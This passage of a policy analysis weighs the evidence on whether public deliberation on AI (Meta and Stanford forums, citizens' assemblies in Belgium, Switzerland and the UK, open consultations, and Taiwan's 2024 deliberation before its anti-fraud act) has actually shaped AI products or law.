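The association also held, slightly more weakly, for people who hadn't spoken on the topic, so it doesn't come only from speakers announcing that they had already changed their minds. But these are correlations, and the briefing could explain them. Participants took the first survey before they saw the briefing, so if it persuaded most members of a group, the group's speakers would sound supportive and its silent members would change their views too.

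Some of the increase in positive views could have come from participants trying a chatbot before or after the discussion. Among American participants in the 2023 forum, the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys, and Haslberger and colleagues found that using ChatGPT made people more likely to see AI as beneficial.

### Do people just follow their group?

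If ten people talk for hours, the less confident ones may go along with the rest. Sharing a room also causes a statistical problem. Suppose that 202 people deliberate in groups of ten, and that members of the same group change their minds in slightly similar ways, with a correlation ρ of 0.05. The poll is then only as precise as one with fewer independent participants:

Effective sample = 202 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05) ≈ 139

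The significance tests in the 2023 report compare each person's answers before and after deliberation, and treat each person's change as independent of everyone else's. Some of the results that were barely significant might not be significant after correcting for dependence between participants.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether people simply drift together. They compared every pair of participants. If Ana supported a proposal more than Ben did before the event and still does afterwards, the pair has kept its order. If Ben is now the stronger supporter, it has switched. Ignoring ties, their measure, Kendall's τ, is

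τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that switched) ÷ all pairs

Four people form six pairs, so if one pair switches order, τ = (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. If everyone moved up by two points, or halfway toward the average, τ would stay at 1. In the 2023 forum, τ was lower among participants than among controls on 93% of questions. Deliberation therefore changed who agreed with whom, which wouldn't have happened if everyone had moved the same proportion of the way toward the average.

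Answering the same survey twice generally brought people's opinions closer together, even without deliberation. If there had been no control group, researchers could have wrongly credited deliberation with creating consensus. Among those who deliberated, disagreement rose on some questions and fell on others.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people could still follow the most persuasive member of their own small group, which would also reshuffle opinions across the whole sample. Goyal and colleagues also counted examples and anecdotes as justification, and a moving personal story could have the same influence as good evidence.

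### Small samples and people who stay home

Taking part demands a lot, and most people decline. The Norwegian researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population and recruited 207, less than 1%. They then used official records to compare participants with everyone who hadn't taken part, which few pollsters can do. The two groups were similar in gender, income and place of birth. But 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 36% of the rest, and 81% had voted in the last national election, compared with 69%.

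The results were nearly identical after weighting for age, gender and county, but those weights don't correct for education or political interest, the characteristics on which participants differed most. If highly educated people respond more strongly to a briefing on AI, the effect in the whole population would be smaller.

For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its online panels. A third were interested in deliberating. Of the 3,974 people invited, 1,545 (39%) took part. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, and they weighted the results by age, gender and education. But about 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or something similar less than a year after its release, so the group was probably more interested in AI than most people.

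The dropout also weakens the comparison with the control group. Goyal and colleagues report that assignment to deliberation or control was random, but 61% of those invited to deliberate dropped out, compared with 26% of the controls, and the organizers didn't survey the people who didn't attend. Those who came may have been unusually ready to change their minds. If support for a proposal rose 10 points more among them than among the controls, and those who didn't attend wouldn't have changed their views, the effect on everyone invited would be 0.39 × 10 = 3.9 points.

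Comparing each person's answers before and after the deliberation removes any fixed difference between those who attended and those who didn't, but the two groups may still differ in how open they are to persuasion.

### What it means when a company pays

Whoever chooses the questions has a lot of influence over a deliberative poll. Meta chose the four countries in 2023. According to its description of the forums, it also helps develop the briefing materials with Stanford and outside experts. A briefing can be accurate and balanced on every proposal even if the list omits the proposals a company would like least. In 2023, participants could say how chatbots should use their data, but the published proposals did not include whether government should test chatbots before release or who should pay when one harms somebody.

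Stanford's main protection is outside review. An advisory committee approved the 2023 briefing and supplied many of the experts. For the forum on AI agents, the reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, academics from two Indian institutions and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. But the Collective Intelligence Project says in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it "joined" Stanford and the companies in convening the public. As a partner in the project, it wasn't an outside reviewer, though it could still have been a careful one.

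The results of Meta's 2023 forum give some reason to trust it. Opposition to using people's conversations without telling them rose by 11 to 16 points, so the forum failed if Meta wanted approval to use them freely. When asked simply whether chatbots should be humanlike, Spaniards became more favorable (from 38% to 54%) while Germans became less favorable. A slanted briefing would probably have had more uniform effects. The results can't show, however, whether the forum left out important questions.

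Meta says the forums have affected its products. In Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the company credits the event with guiding three things:

- features that notify users about AI and what it does with their data
- its approach to what chatbots may remember
- a more neutral default style for its AI agents

It also says that an earlier forum on harassment in virtual reality played a direct role in a tool that automatically mutes abusive speech.

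These are the company's own claims, and a match between a product and what participants wanted shows only congruence. To show responsiveness, we would need to know what Meta would have built without the forum. Many companies that held no forum have also given chatbots a memory and let users control it. A more convincing case would be a profitable feature that Meta dropped because participants objected.

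Meta's account is also selective. It describes an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations as long as users are aware. Between 74% and 84% of participants in each country favored this after deliberating, so the description is only a little generous. The account leaves out that support was higher in every country when users could also delete their history. It also doesn't mention romantic relationships, although more than 70% in every country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship.

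Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* presents the 2024 forum's results as broad support for "a vision for personalized AI", which is what the company plans to sell. Meta's page on the 2025 forum lists findings but no product changes. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", and like Meta's account of the 2024 forum, this reading doesn't require the company to change anything.

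Stanford's lab and Meta responded to some criticism in 2025 by promising to disclose more about how Meta uses the results, call past participants to tell them what happened, and let independent researchers analyze the data. Meta has continued to sponsor forums, including one on AI wearables with 550 people in the United States and India (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*).

### Would everyone else agree?

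A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if everyone had the same briefing, access to the same experts and a weekend to deliberate. Nobody can check this estimate, because the whole public will never go through that process. An ordinary survey is a better and cheaper way to find out what voters think now.

The difference between participants' views and the public's matters to a politician. A Democrat in Congress who had followed the participants in America in One Room would have opposed savings bonds for newborns, because support among Democrats there fell from 62% to 21%. But the voters at home hadn't been to Dallas, so the starting figure was a better guide to what they thought. They may also see no reason to accept the participants' conclusions.

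Fishkin's answer is to let many more people deliberate. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a public holiday before major elections, on which citizens would meet to discuss the issues. Automated moderation also makes large online events cheaper. But most people would still have to want to take part, and two thirds of those YouGov interviewed in 2023 weren't interested in even one event.

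The effects on those who take part may last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the participants and controls from America in One Room again about a year later and found that the two groups differed significantly in how they intended to vote. Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect from their statements about AI after two months. This gives some encouragement to the idea that long discussion can have effects a short text can't, but America in One Room covered immigration, health care and other familiar issues, and nobody has shown that deliberating about AI changes votes.

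Even lasting effects on a few hundred participants don't change national opinion. A deliberative poll can affect AI law only if lawmakers pay attention to it or its arguments reach the wider public. Company forums aren't designed for that, since their results go to product teams. A government can commission a deliberative poll on a question it is about to decide, as Taiwan did in 2024 on AI and information integrity (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*).

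## Citizens' assemblies and public consultations on AI

The effect of a citizens' assembly on policy is easier to look for than that of a poll, because an assembly ends with joint recommendations and we can compare each one with what the government did next. Belgium, Switzerland and the UK have all had assemblies on AI. So far, no law or rule has clearly come from their recommendations.

### How an assembly works

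An assembly starts when a government, university or other organization chooses a question and pays for a group of citizens to discuss it. Whoever commissions the assembly also settles, with the officials concerned, what those officials will owe the members at the end:

- **A promise to consider.** Officials say they will take the recommendations into account. They can then ignore them without explaining why.
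- **A duty to reply.** Officials must answer by a deadline, even if the answer is no. The UK government has a duty like this toward parliamentary committees. For example, it had two months to respond to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).
- **A duty to act.** Officials must carry out the recommendations or put them to a vote. This is rare, but the Canadian province of British Columbia held a referendum on its assembly's proposal for a new electoral system.

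The organizers then write to a large random sample of the population and draw the members from those who volunteer. For the Swiss assembly, they wrote to 7,000 people. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. About 49% of these volunteers had a university-level degree. The organizers used a weighted draw, which gives people from overrepresented groups a lower chance of a seat, and 37.5% of the final 40 members had a degree. That means 15 of about 87 graduates got a seat (17%), compared with 25 of about 90 other volunteers (28%).

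The draw produced a less representative mix of political views. People on the right made up 11% of those who answered the questionnaire, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the assembly. Only 2.5% of the people invited volunteered, so the volunteers may also have differed from everyone else in ways the organizers didn't measure, such as how much they care about AI.

At the end, members vote on a shared text. In Belgium, they voted on whether to include each message in the report. In Switzerland, they voted when they had to choose between proposals, and edited the final wording together on a large screen. Someone who votes for a text may only find it acceptable, so a nearly unanimous vote can hide a lot of disagreement that a deliberative poll would show.

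### Belgium: nine messages and a promise to consider them

Belgium's foreign ministry organized a citizen panel on AI during the country's presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. The organizers sent out 16,200 letters and then drew 60 people, who met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April and were each paid €320. The organizers deliberately drew extra young people, so more than a third of the members were aged 16 to 24.

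The mandate was loose. In the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organizers explain that they suggested discussing how AI might develop instead of recommending what the EU should do. They worried that technical recommendations would soon be out of date. The panel agreed on nine key messages anyway, and several contain fairly specific requests:

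- EU law should treat deepfakes and AI-generated fake news as high risk, not low risk.
- Regulators should assess uses of AI against a set of criteria, including environmental ones, and fine suppliers that fail.
- People should be involved throughout important decisions that use AI, such as medical diagnoses and loans, and not only at the end.
- The EU should help several European AI companies grow, so that no single company dominates.
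- The EU should take the lead in negotiating global agreements on AI.

The panel came too late to influence the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Negotiators had agreed on the act in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met. The panel was instead meant to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029, which EU leaders adopted about a month after the panel presented its report.

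At the closing ceremony in May 2024, officials were friendly but vague. According to FPS Foreign Affairs, the ministry that ran the panel, the Belgian prime minister said in a video that he had heard the message and would take it into account, and he invited the members to come and discuss it. A senior European Commission aide said the report would be useful to the next Commission. Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said some of the ideas were already in the act and others, such as those on education, were new. None of them is on record as accepting or rejecting a particular request at the ceremony, and no later official reply seems to be public in French or Dutch.

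The closest thing to a result came two years later, when the EU banned "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. Euronews (2026) reported in May 2026 that the ban was coming, and the new prohibitions in the AI Act took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban at most partly matches what the panel recommended, because the panel named fake nude images as one of the dangers of deepfakes but asked for stricter treatment of deepfakes in general. There is no evidence that the panel influenced the ban. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the change, described it as a chance to fix a gap in the law.

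The panel had a clearer effect on its own members. On a five-point scale, their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. These changes are about a third of the scale's length and roughly twice as large as those in the Norwegian deliberative poll, but the panel had no control group. Members who trusted AI more still wanted stricter rules on deepfakes, a combination similar to the one in Meta's 2023 forum.

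The panel is also unlikely to have affected policy by changing public opinion. The organizers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came.

### Switzerland: 20 proposals without an official recipient

No government commissioned the Swiss assembly. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organized it with the University of Geneva in November 2025 and shared the cost with a private foundation. Its 40 members came from the French-speaking part of the country. They made 20 proposals, half of them to society at large and half to policymakers. The ones for policymakers include:

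- a new federal office for AI and new technologies
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses
- an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical standards
- official recognition for a label that identifies human-made work
- a federal task force against cybercrime

In the questionnaire before the assembly, 70% of respondents already wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly. The members added detail, such as a levy on job losses (the Belgian panel also suggested a "robot tax"). Few surveys would have produced a proposal that specific, and a legislator can do more with it than with a general wish for strict rules.

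In another proposal, members asked for long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. This is awkward because an EPFL professor, Marcel Salathé, gave the introductory lecture and spoke again on the second day. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they didn't feel manipulated. They might well have asked for the funding anyway, since universities were the most trusted developers of AI in the questionnaire. But EPFL's influence as host would have been easier to rule out if someone from elsewhere had given the lecture.

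The EPFL AI Center published the assembly's results in February 2026. Its project page, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, calls them a "compass for policymakers and civil society alike." Two members of the Swiss parliament spoke to the assembly on its first day, but the final report mentions no official who had promised to respond. There is no sign so far of an official reply or a law based on the proposals.

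### The UK: a panel beside the summit

The People's Panel on AI was much smaller, with 12 planned members chosen by lottery, according to *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) by HVM, the firm that ran the discussions. They were to attend the AI Fringe, a set of events alongside the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The nonprofit Connected by Data organized the panel with money and support from foundations and research institutes. The panel addressed its recommendations jointly to government, industry, civil society and academia, so nobody in particular was responsible for answering them.

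The People's Panel on AI's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). Two weeks later, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023), Connected by Data asked readers to get in touch if they knew of anyone using the recommendations. It gave one example, a mention in an account of an event on AI and climate change. By February 2024, two panel members had spoken at an industry conference and the organizers had written a policy briefing, according to Connected by Data (2024). In the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions*, a researcher who presented an evidence review in Parliament thanked the panel for its input.

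The panel's ideas reached a few people working on AI policy, but no government reply or law can be traced to the panel. Nearly three years later, in September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights still described the UK's rules on AI as patchy, with no single body to coordinate them.

| Assembly | Members | Commissioned by | What officials owed | Official reply | Law or rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
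| UK, 2023 | 12 planned | A nonprofit | Nothing | None traced | None traced |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | The foreign ministry | A promise to consider | General thanks and encouragement | None traced |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | A university | Nothing | None traced | None traced |

### Calls for more assemblies

Two newer official projects are relevant, though neither is mainly about AI. In autumn 2026, about 65 Brussels residents were due to discuss responsible digital technology and write recommendations for the regional government, according to Hannaert's *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* reports that the EU received recommendations in November from a citizens' panel on protecting democracy. It is too early to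 know what either project will lead to.

An Irish parliamentary committee has twice asked for a citizens' assembly on AI. The first request was one of 85 recommendations in an interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the request on June 9, 2026. That day, in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its vice chair, James Geoghegan, was still urging the government, which includes his own party, to set up the assembly, so the government had not acted by then. Ireland would be an interesting test because it has held assemblies before referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion, and its politicians are used to acting on the results.

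In March 2026, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public met in Edinburgh for a day and called for a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. This was a meeting of stakeholders, so it doesn't show how much ordinary people want one. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* mentions no reply from the UK government, and there is no sign of its agreement. The Labour Party, which has governed since 2024, had planned to use citizens' assemblies but dropped the idea before the election, according to Democracy Technologies (2024).

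Most of the visible demand for citizens' assemblies on AI comes from academics and campaigners. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), proposes a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to slow down the development of dangerous AI. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants international talks on AI to include citizen deliberation. A petition asking the UK government to hold an assembly and enact all its recommendations closed in September 2025 with only 85 signatures (Parallel Parliament, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*). Yet 60% of UK adults in a 2025 survey said they had no meaningful input on government decisions about AI. They may never have heard of the petition, or may not think of an assembly as the solution.

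### Open consultations

A cheaper way to ask the public is an open consultation, in which a government publishes a document and anyone can comment. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three of them:

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | A national plan for AI |
| Time to comment | About 2 months | About 5 weeks | 9 days |
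| Comments | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Share from individuals | 36% of those published | 74% | About 1% |
| What the government did next | Published a response that linked comments to actions | Published a report that didn't show what the comments had changed | Published the final plan six days later with the same structure |

Australia received about 20 comments per million people, and the United States about 1. The American consultation covered a narrower subject and asked 9 questions with 52 sub-questions, which few people without a professional interest would attempt. Australia also held roundtables and an online town hall. News of a scandal there, over an automated system that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, may have encouraged people to comment. In Colombia, officials announced the consultation without attaching the draft plan, and more than half of the comments came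 from academics.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. Their case is strongest for Colombia, where the ministry told them that it had analyzed the comments carefully and included the relevant ones, but the final plan didn't identify any changes. For the United States, the evidence is mostly a lack of documentation. Comments can influence officials who never record it, so they may still have had an effect.

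The verdict seems a bit harsh on Australia. Its government set up a temporary expert group to help design AI safeguards, and presented this as a response to submitters who had asked for specialized oversight. Nobody knows whether the government would have done so anyway, but this link between public input and a government decision is still better documented than any from the three assemblies. The group was only advisory, and its mandate ended in September 2024.

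The main weakness of open consultations is that people choose for themselves whether to take part. Suppose the public is evenly divided on whether to restrict downloadable AI models, but opponents of restrictions are three times as likely to comment. Then their share of the comments is

(0.5 × 3) ÷ (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%

Anonymous commenters in the American consultation strongly favored open models, and ten thousand more comments wouldn't bring the share in favor any closer to 50%. Their support is very weak evidence of what other Americans wanted.

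If everyone invited by lottery took part, the errors would be random and favor neither side, but they could be large, about 13 percentage points either way for a panel of 60. Real assemblies fall between this and pure self-selection, because the organizers choose whom to invite but only a few percent of those people volunteer.

Consultations are still a decent way to collect arguments, even though they are a bad way to count supporters. An insurer or a software company may know about a practical problem with a draft rule that 60 randomly chosen people would never think of. Many people don't expect governments to listen anyway. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey in which an average of only 32% of people across OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) thought it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

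### Too much power or too little?

Some critics think citizens' assemblies give too much power to a few dozen people nobody elected. Organizers usually reply that assemblies only advise legislators, who still make the decisions. Maarten Demarsin, who helped organize the Belgian panel, told Democracy Technologies that it was not meant to replace legislators. He would have considered it an "amazing success" if the EU had taken the findings into account in its plans for AI.

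This answers the objection, at least for the assemblies on AI so far. But it leaves them open to the opposite complaint, that a government can hold an assembly, praise its members and then do what it had always planned. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, argue that this happened in Belgium. They attended all three weekends and interviewed organizers. Among their observations:

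- Most of the more than 40 experts came from academia, consulting and business. There were no critical experts from trade unions or from groups that campaign on digital rights.
- The organizers gave members no introductory briefing. They did share a list of books and films, which included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division.
- When a member asked why the discussion of AI in war had left out Israel, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else.
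- The organizers thought members had become too critical of AI, and changed the choice of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" this.

The last point is the most damaging, since it means members' trust in AI could have risen at least partly because the organizers decided to make them more positive about it.

Petit and Oleart are less convincing on what the members wrote. They describe the economic proposals as mostly about private investment, low taxes and partnerships with business, with little attention to the environment. But the panel's report has a chapter on the environment. It also calls monopolies in AI unsustainable and raises the ideas of a robot tax and a universal basic income. On deepfakes, the members openly disagreed with the AI Act. The Belgian government acknowledged "some distance" between citizens' concerns and the act in a press release from its Presidency of the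 Council of the EU, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024). A government that only wanted approval for existing policy would have had little reason to publicize that.

Petit and Oleart have better evidence of selective listening from an earlier EU panel. In 2023, the European Commission asked 150 citizens how to develop "desirable and fair virtual worlds", but not whether the EU should support them at all. The panel made 23 recommendations. The Commission's own plan, published a few months later, mentioned them only on specific points or where they supported its arguments.

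If governments had to reply to every recommendation in writing, this kind of selective use would be much easier to notice, and elected politicians would still make the final decision. The replies would not prove that an assembly had changed anything, because officials could accept the proposals they already liked and reject the rest. It would be better evidence if a government stated its position before the assembly met, then changed it afterwards and gave the recommendations as the reason.

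## Taiwan's 2024 deliberation and its anti-fraud law

Taiwan's deliberation, unlike the assemblies in Belgium, Switzerland and the UK, seems to have been followed by a law within months. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, often tells how the government asked a random group of citizens in March 2024 what to do about deepfake scam advertisements. More than 85% were happy with the resulting package of policies, and the rest could live with it. "So, it became law," says Tang, and in 2025 deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94%.

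The citizens met in 2024, and the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act that July. But before the citizens met, the government had already announced that it was drafting an anti-fraud law, and most of the citizens already wanted strict rules for platforms.

### The event

The fullest account of the deliberation is the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. From these, the organizers chose a group that resembled the population in age, gender and region. A total of 447 people met online for a deliberative poll on the afternoon of March 23. They formed 44 groups, including 12 of people who work in digital jobs.

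Fewer than 1% of the people who got a message responded. About 88% of participants had a college education, and 93% needed a computer or the internet at work, though the organizers had aimed for roughly half.

They discussed four questions, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* also lists. The first was whether to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms or government supervision. The other three were about how platforms should use AI to analyze threats to information integrity, to help users maintain it and to raise standards. ("Information integrity" means roughly that information is accurate and that people can tell where it comes from.)

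None of the four questions mentions fraud or advertising, though Tang describes the event as a response to scam ads. The subjects overlap, since a fake video of a celebrity recommending a stock is also false information. But someone who wants platforms to label AI-generated posts hasn't necessarily said who should compensate scam victims.

### Most participants already agreed

The ministry's report gives results for 17 proposals. These are some of them, with the earlier figures calculated from the changes it reports:

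| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that damage it by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| AI systems that violate the standards should be suspended until corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% |
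| Platforms should detect and label AI-generated posts | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyze content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Support fell for 14 of the 17 proposals. Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the ministry compared participants' answers with their earlier ones, without a control group. The drop was larger for the disclosure of algorithms, which lost the support of more than a quarter of all participants, and the ministry doesn't explain why.

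After deliberating, participants correctly answered about half a question more on average, and more of them saw AI as having both positive and negative effects on daily life. But what they learned didn't create the demand for regulation. An ordinary survey on March 22 would have found even more support for fines than the deliberation did. At most, the event could show that people still support fines after an afternoon of counterarguments.

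The first two rows of the table are also hard to reconcile. At least 71% of participants must have agreed both that platforms should bear primary responsibility and that the government should. Agreement bias probably explains some of this overlap. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' summary of the discussions, some participants preferred self-regulation based on public feedback, while others wanted strict government standards and penalties.

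According to Tang, a language model combined ideas from all the rooms into a core package, participants voted on it, and the result went to members of parliament. That vote would settle this question, but the ministry's report doesn't include a vote on a package. The 85% figure may come from a separate vote or from the survey, in which nine of the 17 proposals ended above 85%.

### The bill was already under way

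Taiwan's government had been working on fraud for almost two years when the participants met:

- July 2022: The cabinet adopts national anti-fraud guidelines. Yu (2024), in *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, a review of the country's responses to foreign information manipulation, describes a fundamental shift of priority toward fraud from that year on.
- May 2023: The legislature passes five anti-fraud laws, which include identity checks on online advertisers, a ban on misleading investment ads and liability for platforms.
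- March 21, 2024: The Interior Ministry says it is drafting a special anti-fraud law and plans to send it to the legislature in late April, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported the next day.
- March 23, 2024: The deliberation takes place.
- May 9, 2024: The cabinet approves the bill, with Tang at the news conference, according to Chin, in *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*.
- July 12, 2024: The legislature passes it.
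- January 1, 2025: Platforms' duties to verify and disclose who is behind an ad take effect.

The March 21 announcement rules out a simple sequence in which citizens asked for a law and the government then wrote one. Later government statements also describe a different origin. In *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024), a press release on the passage of four anti-fraud laws, the Ministry of Justice says it drafted them to carry out the national guidelines. The Executive Yuan's *全民反詐打擊詐騙 共築信任社會* (2024), a cabinet statement from that November, credits the Interior Ministry and other ministries with completing the legislation.

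Tang also counts the amendment to the Digital Signature Act, passed in May 2024, as a result of the deliberation, but the amendment was already before the legislature when the participants met. A digital signature proves cryptographically who signed something.

### Which clauses match?

The deliberation could still have changed the existing bill, because the cabinet had asked the Interior Ministry to collect proposals from other ministries and didn't approve the bill until nearly seven weeks after the deliberation. The table compares what participants wanted with the rules that already existed and with the final act, to show where participants could have made a difference. The last column follows *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners.

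| Subject | Already law in 2023 | Participants' view in the ministry's report | The 2024 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Platforms verify who places investment ads | Leaned toward an anonymous digital ID for every user | Platforms verify who places and who pays for any ad |
| Liability | Platforms can be liable for investment scam ads | Heavy fines, with no mention of compensation | Platforms that fail to act on suspected scam ads can owe victims compensation, and fines apply too |
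| Deepfakes | Longer sentences for fraud that uses them | Labels on AI-generated content | Ads must disclose an AI-generated likeness of a person |

The 2024 act extended the rules on identity and liability from investment ads to fraudulent ads in general. Liability is the clearest example of an older idea, because Tang, while still minister, said the existing investment scam law already made platforms liable instead of fining them. Yet Tang later listed liability for investment scams among the measures participants had discussed, along with mandatory digital signatures and slowing connections to TikTok if it refused to accept the rules.

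The ministry's report mentions none of these three ideas, but participants may have discussed them, since the report only summarizes what 44 groups said. Within days of the event, Tang said participants favored digital signatures for paid advertising. But by then Tang was also describing such signatures as a planned part of the bill, so participants had very little time to get them added. The act didn't make digital signatures mandatory, and platforms can instead use one-time passwords or check bank accounts, for example.

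The deepfake-labeling duty is the part of the act that the deliberation most plausibly influenced. Participants discussed such labels and strongly supported them, and the five laws of 2023 did not obviously require them on ads. The act also makes platforms suspend the accounts of suspected scam advertisers, while 87% of participants wanted platforms to suspend users who seriously violate information standards. Neither provision closely matches what participants supported. The act requires labels only on ads that show an artificial version of a person, whereas participants wanted labels on AI-generated posts of any kind.

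Matches like these could also have other sources. The Ministry of Digital Affairs consulted Meta while writing the law, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The ministry's *一定規模之網路廣告平臺計算基準總說明* cites the UK's Online Safety Act as a model for the rule on which platforms are large enough to fall under Taiwan's law.

### Did the deliberation shape the law, support it or just come first?

If the deliberation shaped the text, at least one clause should differ from what it would have been without the event. The Ministry of Digital Affairs writes that the cabinet's "recently proposed" draft corresponds to public expectations, but it doesn't quite claim that the deliberation changed the draft. In its first news release, *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI to promote*, the ministry said the participants' views would be a reference for AI policy and announced a meeting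 about AI evaluation, but didn't mention the anti-fraud bill.

A second possibility is that the event gave political cover to a bill the government already wanted. Tang says that the 85% figure "convinced the parliament", where no party had a majority. A broader bill on digital platforms had failed in 2022, and one expert told the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, that internet users, opposition parties and small platforms had all turned against it. Evidence that ordinary people accept strict rules for platforms could have helped the government avoid another failure.

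Legislators probably didn't need much convincing, though. Lo, a law professor, wrote that the new laws passed in two months without much debate, and took this as a sign of both high consensus and public dissatisfaction with fraud. Reported losses had roughly doubled, from NT$4.25 billion in 2020 to more than NT$8.8 billion in 2023, according to the Taipei Times. People who know someone who lost their savings can want a law against scams without knowing much about AI.

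The remaining possibility is that two parts of the same government happened to work on related problems in the same spring, and Tang later connected them. Yu's timeline of Taiwan's responses includes the 2024 anti-fraud laws but not the deliberation. Yu even lists a lack of deliberation before legislation among the main shortcomings of national and international responses to information manipulation.

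The act would very probably have passed without the deliberation. Whether the event made it pass faster or changed a clause is an open question, and Tang's position as both host of the event and a member of the cabinet makes some influence plausible. Tang doesn't claim that participants replaced legislators, and says that writing the law remained the legislators' job. A handful of documents could settle most of this:

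- The Interior Ministry's draft from before March 23. If it already required labels on deepfakes, the best candidate for influence disappears.
- The digital ministry's comments on that draft. A new clause that cites the participants would be strong evidence that they shaped the text.
- The core package itself, with the date and the number of votes. This would show whether participants supported advertiser signatures and liability, or only the proposals in the survey.
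- Records of the legislature's debates. If no legislator mentioned the deliberation, it probably did little to convince them.

### Did the scam ads disappear?

If the 94% fall is real, the law may have worked, but that would not be evidence that the deliberation produced the law.

Tang attributes the figure to official sources but describes it in different ways. In one version, deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% throughout 2025. In another, "impersonation scam ads" fell by that much within 12 months of the law taking effect. A third version is that Taiwanese social media no longer has any deepfake ads. Scams, impersonation ads and deepfake ads are different things, so a fall in one needn't mean an equal fall in the others.

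The government's own published results don't include the figure. In September 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, an average of about 380,000 a month. TikTok removed another 45,063 over two quarters after reports from the authorities. These numbers don't measure whether scam ads became rarer, because removals can rise when scammers place more ads or when a platform gets better at finding them. They do show that scammers were still trying, and that authorities were still finding scam ads on TikTok in the winter of 2025–26.

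Other evidence suggests that investment fraud is far from solved. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that in August 2025 the premier said the public was unlikely to be satisfied with progress against fraud, and that fake investments were still among the five main types of scam the government was targeting. In a 2025 survey by National Taiwan University researchers, 75% of respondents had received suspicious investment messages, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan’s 2025 misinformation survey*. Neither directly contradicts Tang, because scammers who can no longer buy ads with a celebrity's face can still send private messages. So the ads could fall by 94% while people lost almost as much money as before.

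A large fall in ads that impersonate famous people is plausible, but the act may not be the only cause. In late May 2024, before the act passed, the Ministry of Digital Affairs opened an email address for public figures to report fake ads. The ministry said that 44 public figures were using it by the end of August, and that some of them said the problem was coming under control. Google had also restricted financial ads in Taiwan to authorized companies since 2022.

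The act requires platforms to publish yearly transparency reports, and the first were due by the end of 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025). These list the ads and accounts that platforms took down, so they have the same weakness as the ministry's totals. A better test would be to count, month by month, how many victims in police reports of investment fraud since 2023 first met the scammer through an ad.

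## Experiments and surveys with lawmakers

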